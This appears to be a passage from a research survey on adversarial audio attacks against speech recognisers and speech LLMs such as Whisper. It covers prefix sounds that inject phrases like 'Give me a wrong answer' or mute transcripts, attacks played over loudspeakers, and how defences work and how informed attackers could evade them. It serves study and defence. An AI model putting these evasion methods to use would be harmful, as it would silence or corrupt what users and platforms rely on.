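The averages are 91.5% for adding a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. These are high, but the loudspeaker was close to the recording laptop in the indoor tests, 20 centimetres away for adding a phrase and 10 centimetres away for replacing the transcript. The speech came from two recordings indoors and one in the car, each played many times, so the percentages measure how reliably the attack repeats more than how well it works on different speech.

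In a second test, five people spoke to a laptop running Whisper base. An attacker played a prefix as each person began to speak or paused, 50 times per person for each goal. Liu and colleagues report that the attack remained effective for all five, including two with Chinese accents.

Twenty listeners, who had not been told that some of the sounds were attacks, rated how natural the sounds were on a scale from 1 to 5. The prefixes averaged 2.4 to 2.9, depending on the model, and real environmental sounds averaged 4.1. The prefixes may go unnoticed in a busy room, but these ratings are weak support for calling them inconspicuous.

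One demonstration by Liu and colleagues was also an unplanned test of transfer. They attacked a voice assistant that uses Whisper, and Whisper's transcript of a question about the capital of the United States began with "Give me a wrong answer." Zoom was also transcribing in the same room, and its transcript contained only the question. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the phrase is not audible as speech. The prefix, which was learned on Whisper, also had no visible effect on Zoom's recogniser, though a single case can't show much.

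### Playing a muting segment aloud

No one appears to have published a test of a muting segment played through a loudspeaker. Liu and colleagues write that the earlier prefix attacks on Whisper, including muting, were tested only on digital audio. All muting rates reported so far therefore apply to segments that reach the model exactly as the optimiser produced them.

GhostPrefix makes it plausible that muting could work through the air. In the office, its targeted prefixes made Whisper base write a false sentence and stop in 90% of 60 trials, so a played sound can trigger the end token early. However, Whisper learned to choose the end token after a complete sentence. It is less usual for it to do so before writing any words, and distortions from playback might affect the two cases differently.

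The existing muting segments would probably need retraining to work through the air. Raina and colleagues trained theirs to start at the first sample of the recording, but a live microphone is often on before the attacker acts, so room noise would come first. GhostPrefix's training deals with this by including random silence. An attacker who plays a sound during a conversation also doesn't know when each of Whisper's 30-second windows begins. Echoes would spread the end of the segment into the first words of the speech.

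Loudness is another difficulty. Raina and colleagues warn that background noise may contaminate a segment with a very low amplitude limit. The limit applies only to the audio file, so an attacker can turn up the loudspeaker, but people nearby will then hear the segment more clearly. GhostPrefix does not show how quiet a played sound can be, because it limits only how far the prefix differs from a notification or car horn, which can itself be loud.

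A playback test of muting would also have to rule out simpler reasons for an empty transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes a useful control: unaltered speech played and recorded in the same way as the attacked speech. The study computed a separate attack for each recording, played the results indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the attacked speech, so playback alone explains little of the damage.

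Experiments on muting need more than clean speech as a control, because heavy noise can also prevent output. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), researchers tested AudioShield, a method that alters speech to protect it from automatic transcription, by playing recordings from a laptop to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. The rival methods in the comparison added so much noise that the assistants sometimes produced no output. The researchers counted those cases as failures because success required an output with more than half of its characters wrong.

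A perfect muting attack would score zero under that rule. The ordinary definition of the muted share would count loud noise that drowns the speech as a success, so an experimenter would have to play random noise of the same length and volume as the segment, and credit the segment only with the additional recordings it silences.

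## Defences

A defender can change the audio before it reaches the model, restrict when the decoder may stop, compare the output with other evidence, or retrain the model. Neither Raina and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a defence against their muting segments. Wong and Shen tested two defences, both of which change the audio, and only with Whisper tiny.en. Most of the other evidence comes from attacks with different goals, and several of the defences have only been proposed.

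### Compression and filters, tested on muting

Wong and Shen used a 0.64-second segment with an amplitude limit of 0.005, which muted tiny.en on every test recording. They measured how much of the attack's power was left after a defence d:

retained power = 100% · [M(d(a ⊕ x)) − M(d(x))] / [M(a ⊕ x) − M(x)],

where M is a measure such as the muted share, taken over all the test recordings. With one of their filters, for example, 35% of the attacked recordings and 1% of the clean ones gave empty outputs. Without it, the figures were 100% and 1.5%, so the retained power is 34/98.5, or 34.5%.

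This measure can make a bad defence look good. A defence that deleted all the audio would have a retained power of zero, because every output would be empty with or without the segment. Evaluating a defence therefore also requires the error rate on clean speech.

Mu-law compression, a telephone standard, stores each sample in 8 bits instead of 16. It rescales a sample x to

sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln 256,

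which spreads quiet values apart and squeezes loud ones together, and the receiver reverses the formula. Wong and Shen tried both the compressed signal and the restored one. The segment still muted every recording, and the clean error rate changed by less than a point.

This failure is unsurprising because mu-law preserves quiet sounds best and the adversarial segment is quiet. At an amplitude of 0.005, rounding to 8 bits changes a sample by at most about 0.0002, or 4% of its value. Giving the model the compressed signal may help the attacker, since compression raises an amplitude of 0.005 about thirtyfold and one of 0.1 only sixfold. The published formulas also contain no rounding step, so if the code followed them exactly, the restored signal was identical to the original.

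The low-pass filter did better. It weakens frequencies above a cut-off and leaves most of the speech intact. The table gives the results for tiny.en.

| Cut-off | Muted share, attacked | Retained power | Error rate, attacked | Error rate, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55.0% | 54.3% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
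| 7 kHz | 35.0% | 34.5% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37.0% | 36.0% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55.0% | 54.8% | 78.6% | 56.3% |

At its best, the filter still let the segment mute about a third of the recordings. When it prevented muting, it usually restored the transcript too. Muted recordings have an error rate of 100%, so the unmuted ones must have averaged about 55% at 6.5 kHz, close to the rate without an attack, and about 68% at 7 kHz.

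Lowering the filter's cut-off from 7.5 to 7 kHz reduced the share of muted recordings from 99.5% to 35%, although by Wong and Shen's formula it weakens a 7 kHz tone by only about another 1.2 decibels. They suggest that the attack may depend on frequencies between 6.5 and 7 kHz, but a 5 kHz cut-off weakens those frequencies even more and left 55% of the recordings muted. The segment may instead depend on the exact shape of the spectrum. All the figures come from one segment, so another might have a different best cut-off.

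The filter appears to reduce accuracy on clean speech only negligibly, but a small loss would be hard to detect because the error rate was already high. Without any attack or filter, tiny.en had an error rate of 56.9% in this test and about 37% in Wong and Shen's other tests, and they do not explain the difference. The segment was also four times quieter than those of Raina and colleagues, and nobody has reported how the filter affects a louder one.

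An attacker who expects a filter can include it in training. Liu and colleagues already train GhostPrefix with random low-pass cut-offs between 4 and 8 kHz so that it still works when played through loudspeakers. That range covers every cut-off in the table.

### Noise, resampling and codecs, tested on other attacks

Olivier and Raj tested randomised smoothing, an older defence, on Whisper base in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the audio before recognition, in the hope of masking the adversarial pattern while leaving the speech recognisable to the model. Their attack added a perturbation computed for each recording to cause transcription errors. The table gives word error rates, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

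| Audio | No added noise | Noise with σ = 0.02 | Noise with σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean speech | 3.4% | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| attack 35 dB below the speech | 90.3% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| attack 40 dB below the speech | 80.4% | 21.4% | 27.8% |

The weaker noise undid most of the damage but nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech. The stronger noise gave worse results in all three cases.

Smoothing might also mask a muting segment. With σ = 0.02, the noise is at least as strong as any segment with an amplitude limit of 0.02. However, the attacker can raise that limit, though this makes the segment more audible. Smoothing's mathematical guarantee would not help, because it covers only changes whose size (the square root of the sum of the squared samples) is at most a few times σ. A 0.64-second segment at the limit of 0.02 can reach a size of 0.02 · √10,240, or about 2, which is 100 times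 σ.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested newer defences on Qwen2-Audio against a four-second noise that made the model write "Hey Qwen". The defences were three changes to the audio: a different sample rate, noise reduction that suppresses weak frequencies, and EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio and reconstructs it. They applied each change to the original noise file and to a phone recording of the noise played from a laptop.

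| Change to the audio | Success, original file | Success, re-recorded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| sample rate × 0.8 or 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| sample rate × 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec was the most effective defence, and the re-recorded noise was easier to defeat than the original file. A service that receives audio through a microphone may therefore be easier to protect than one that accepts uploads. These percentages seem to come from repeated sampling with a single noise, so they are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against other noises. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how the changes affect the transcription of ordinary speech. This omission matters most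 for the low bit rates and the large changes in sample rate.

Muting could be harder to disrupt than the "Hey Qwen" attack because it requires only the end token, rather than several correct tokens in a row.

Other proposals clean the audio with generative models. One is AudioPure, a diffusion method listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). Diffusion methods add noise to the recording, then remove it with a network trained on clean audio, ideally removing the adversarial pattern too. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of voice cloning, reports that this approach had the best results of its time on spoken commands. It describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective. The results on spoken commands may not carry over to free transcription, because a command recogniser picks from a short list of words.

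Purification can also damage clean speech. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) addresses a related problem by using a detector to set the purification strength for each recording. A transcription service could do the same and leave most of its audio nearly untouched.

### Attackers who know the defence

The results for filters and codecs come from attackers who did not know what the defender would do. An informed attacker would look for a segment that works after the defence:

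maximise over a: Σⱼ E over d of log P(y₁ = end token | d(a ⊕ xⱼ), y₀),

where d is drawn at random from the changes that the defender might apply. EnCodec is a neural network, so the attacker can pass gradients through it, with an approximation at the step where it rounds values.

Sadasivan and colleagues found that adversarial noise learned without random time shifts failed when they shifted it, while noise learned with the shifts still worked. They infer from this that attackers could also adapt to their three defences, but they did not test it.

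Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern. Steady noise barely weakens GhostPrefix, whose training includes such noise, but its success drops noticeably when short clicks, claps or tones overlap the opening sound. They recommend adding such bursts deliberately, which would somewhat reduce accuracy and add delay, but they give no figures. An attacker could respond by adding random clicks to the training. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wong and Shen trained a muting segment against a defence, so it is unclear how much louder or longer an adapted segment would have to be.

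### Cutting off the opening sound

A prepended segment doesn't overlap the speech, so a defender can try to remove all of it. The muting studies do not test this. Cutting the first 0.64 seconds would delete an entire Whisper segment, but it would also delete about two words from a recording that starts with speech. Cutting 3.2 seconds, the length of the main Qwen2-Audio segment, would delete about nine words.

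If a defence cuts a fixed length of audio from the start of the input, an attacker can defeat it by putting silence or ordinary sound before the adversarial segment. The segment would then have to work from a later position, which Wong and Shen's results suggest is possible but less reliable.

A voice activity detector is more selective because it classifies short stretches of audio as speech or non-speech, and the software passes only the speech to the recogniser. The detector would probably remove the published segments, which resemble static. Whisper's own detector found speech in the attacked recordings, but it judges a whole 30-second window, and those windows contained speech. Liu and colleagues disguise the segment as a phone notification or a car horn to fool listeners, but a detector that keeps only speech would still remove it.

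These detectors sometimes cut off quiet words or the beginnings of sentences. They also suit Qwen2-Audio poorly, because users can ask that model about music and background sounds, which the detectors would delete. An attacker could respond by training the segment to pass as speech, which adds a second term to the objective, or by mixing the sound into the speech. Lu and colleagues' additive sounds muted a small attention model almost every time.

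An eavesdropper can use the same methods. Anyone who protects private recordings with a muting segment has to assume that the eavesdropper will not cut off the first second.

### Forbidding an early end token

If the decoder sets the end token's probability to zero at the first text position, the transcript cannot be empty. Whisper's software has such a rule, but it does not prevent empty transcripts when timestamps are on. A stricter rule would also ban the end token directly after the opening timestamp. A minimum length would extend the ban to the first n text tokens.

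The ban guarantees some text, but that text may be wrong or only one stray token long.

Forcing a model to write can replace a missing transcript with a false one, which readers may find harder to notice. The closest evidence comes from Granite-Speech. Ma and colleagues observed that when length-normalised beam search made its empty outputs less common, the model sometimes wrote invented or repeated phrases instead.

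The ban also causes errors when there is no attack. Zolkepli found that Whisper already invents words for many silent recordings, and a minimum length would force it to do so for all of them. An hour-long recording has 120 windows of 30 seconds, so if 20 contain only silence, the transcript gains 20 pieces of invented text. With a speech LLM, a minimum length would also spoil short answers, such as "yes" or the speaker's gender.

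Applying the ban only when a separate detector finds speech would avoid most of this problem. The minimum number of words could also depend on the length of the speech. A rule of one word for every two seconds would require three words for a six-second recording, in which a typical LibriSpeech reader says about 17. This rule would make mistakes on slow speakers and on singing that the detector classifies as speech.

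To get around a minimum output length, an attacker can aim for a short fixed phrase followed by the end token. Lu and colleagues made their attention model output "thank you" and stop as reliably as they made it output nothing. Liu and colleagues made Whisper medium output a chosen sentence and stop on 98.8% of recordings, and Whisper small on 99.6%. This took longer sounds and a higher amplitude limit than muting did, but they did not look for the shortest or quietest sound that would work, so a minimum length probably hinders an attacker less than the difference suggests.

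A harmless phrase may even evade moderation better than an empty transcript, because it passes the filter and does not set off an alarm for missing text.

A developer can also try to protect a speech LLM through its written instructions. Sadasivan and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, but their "Hey Qwen" attack still succeeded every time when played through the air. The instruction helped only slightly against noise meant to spoil transcription, lowering the average perplexity of the outputs from 14.1 to 12.0. Sadasivan and colleagues did not test the instruction against muting, but Ma and colleagues' segments still worked in most tests after the prompt was changed.

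### Checking with a second recogniser

A muting segment learned on one Whisper model has no effect on most others, so Raina and colleagues propose transcribing the audio with several different models. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists one such system, MVP-EARS, which cross-checks the outputs of multiple recognisers. If one model returns a sentence and another returns nothing, a transcription service can keep the sentence or send the recording to a person.

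Raina and colleagues object that each added model requires more computation and that few deployed systems use more than one. But the second model can be much smaller than the first, because it only has to show that there are words to transcribe. Whisper tiny, for example, has about 5% as many parameters as Whisper medium.

Combining two models from the same family is a weak defence against an attacker who knows both. Raina and colleagues, for example, used joint training to produce one audio segment that mutes both tiny.en and medium.en.

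A CTC recogniser is a better model to pair with an attention decoder because it is very hard to silence with a prepended sound. Liu and colleagues suggest running the two in parallel and rejecting the result when their outputs disagree. The two models can share an encoder, which saves most of the extra computation. One sound could then disturb both outputs, but garbled CTC text and an empty transcript would still disagree. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to make the CTC output blank at every frame.

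Ordinary mistakes would also make the two models disagree, especially in noisy recordings and in languages that only one of them supports. A service could reject fewer good transcripts by acting only when the CTC output contains several words and the other output contains none. Liu and colleagues do not test the idea or estimate its error rate.

*Safety in Embodied AI* also describes a check that needs no second model. Yang and colleagues compare the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. This suits prepended muting well because the second half of a recording leaves out the muting segment, so when the service transcribes that half by itself, the model should write text that is missing from the full transcript. The check adds about half the computation of another full transcription. To evade it, an attacker would have to repeat the segment throughout the recording,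 where people are more likely to notice it and where it would have to work in the middle of speech.

### Recognising a repeated segment

An attacker who puts the same universal segment before every recording makes the segment easier to detect. Liu and colleagues propose collecting about the first second of many audio streams and comparing their spectra, or the vectors that a speech model computes from them, to find openings that sound alike.

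Many harmless recordings also share an opening, such as a channel's jingle or an app's start-up sound, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. Comparing openings also delays live transcription, because the system must first collect the opening sound. An attacker can reduce the similarity by training several segments from different random initialisations. Each segment takes at most about a day to train on one GPU, so a determined attacker could train 20.

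Because the segment is universal, the service could test for it more directly by cutting the opening from a suspicious recording, placing it before a few recordings with known transcripts, and transcribing the results. A universal muting segment should empty most of the new transcripts, while a jingle should leave them nearly unchanged, as random audio did in Raina and colleagues' experiments. The test requires a few extra transcriptions per suspicious recording. It would miss a segment computed for one recording alone, which someone uploading a video has time to make.

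Research on backdoors shows how well such detectors work in a simpler setting. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger sound that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training. *SpeechGuard* (2026) detects trigger sounds in models that recognise spoken commands. When set to wrongly reject 1% of clean recordings, it missed no random-noise triggers on one model but 16.1% of environmental-noise triggers on another. Its second stage masks the suspected trigger, which lowered the attack's success by more than 90%. Masking a random-noise trigger also damaged the speech, because the noise spread over many frequencies. A prepended muting segment also spreads over many frequencies, but it does not overlap the speech, so removing it should do less harm.

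### Alarms for speech without a transcript

An operator can look for the attack's effect without knowing what the adversarial segment sounds like. A separate detector checks each recording for speech, and the system raises an alarm if the detector finds speech but the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues note that few deployed recognisers include any attack detection.

The difficulty is that muted recordings are probably rare. Suppose that a platform transcribes 1,000,000 clips, of which 1,000 are muted. The alarm detects 95% of the muted clips and goes off by mistake for 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show the arithmetic:

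- true alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- false alarms: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
- all alarms: 5,945

Only about one in six alarms (16%) is real, although the detector classifies more than 99% of clips correctly. If only 10 clips were muted, an average of 9.5 out of about 5,009 alarms would be real, or one in 527.

The false alarm rate may be higher than 0.5%. In Wong and Shen's filter tests, tiny.en produced no text for 0.5% to 1.5% of the unattacked recordings of talks. Larger models may do better on speech, but music and crowd noise that a detector mistakes for speech would add false alarms.

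The alarm is still useful for choosing which clips to give an expensive check. Sending all 5,945 flagged clips to a second recogniser would increase the number of transcriptions by only 0.6%. If this recogniser wrote several words for 98% of the muted clips and 10% of the false alarms, 931 muted clips and about 500 others would remain, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. A person could review these clips, or the service could use the second transcript.

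An alarm for empty output misses truncated transcripts and fixed phrases. Comparing the number of words with the seconds of speech would catch many of these, though not a fixed phrase of normal length, but would also raise more false alarms. To notice selective muting, the operator would also have to count alarms separately for each language and speaker group.

### Training the model on attacked audio

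The other defences leave the model as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself by including attacked recordings, with their correct transcripts, in the training data. Against a universal segment, its aim is to

minimise over θ: max over a of Σⱼ −log P_θ(yⱼ | a ⊕ xⱼ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and yⱼ for the correct transcript. The inner step finds the most harmful segment for the current model, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model transcribes the speech anyway.

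Solving the inner problem completely at every step would take far too long. A practical version would train a few segments, retrain the model on them, attack the new model, and repeat. With one new segment per round, 20 rounds would take 168 GPU hours for Whisper medium and about 460 for a speech LLM, to train the segments alone. Liu and colleagues recommend using many different universal segments, including versions distorted to simulate loudspeakers and rooms. Ma and colleagues call for more robust training but don't propose a method.

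The effect of adversarial training on the recognition of clean speech is uncertain. Liu and colleagues warn that it may make recognition worse. Olivier and Raj are more hopeful, because adversarially robust models in other fields often perform better on unfamiliar data. None of them tested adversarial training on a speech-language model.

Testing the retrained model would require learning new segments on it, with several random starts and at least as much computation as the original attack. Reusing the old segments would be misleading, since they might fail merely because the model's weights had changed. Segments learned on one Whisper model generally fail on another, even though neither was trained to resist them.
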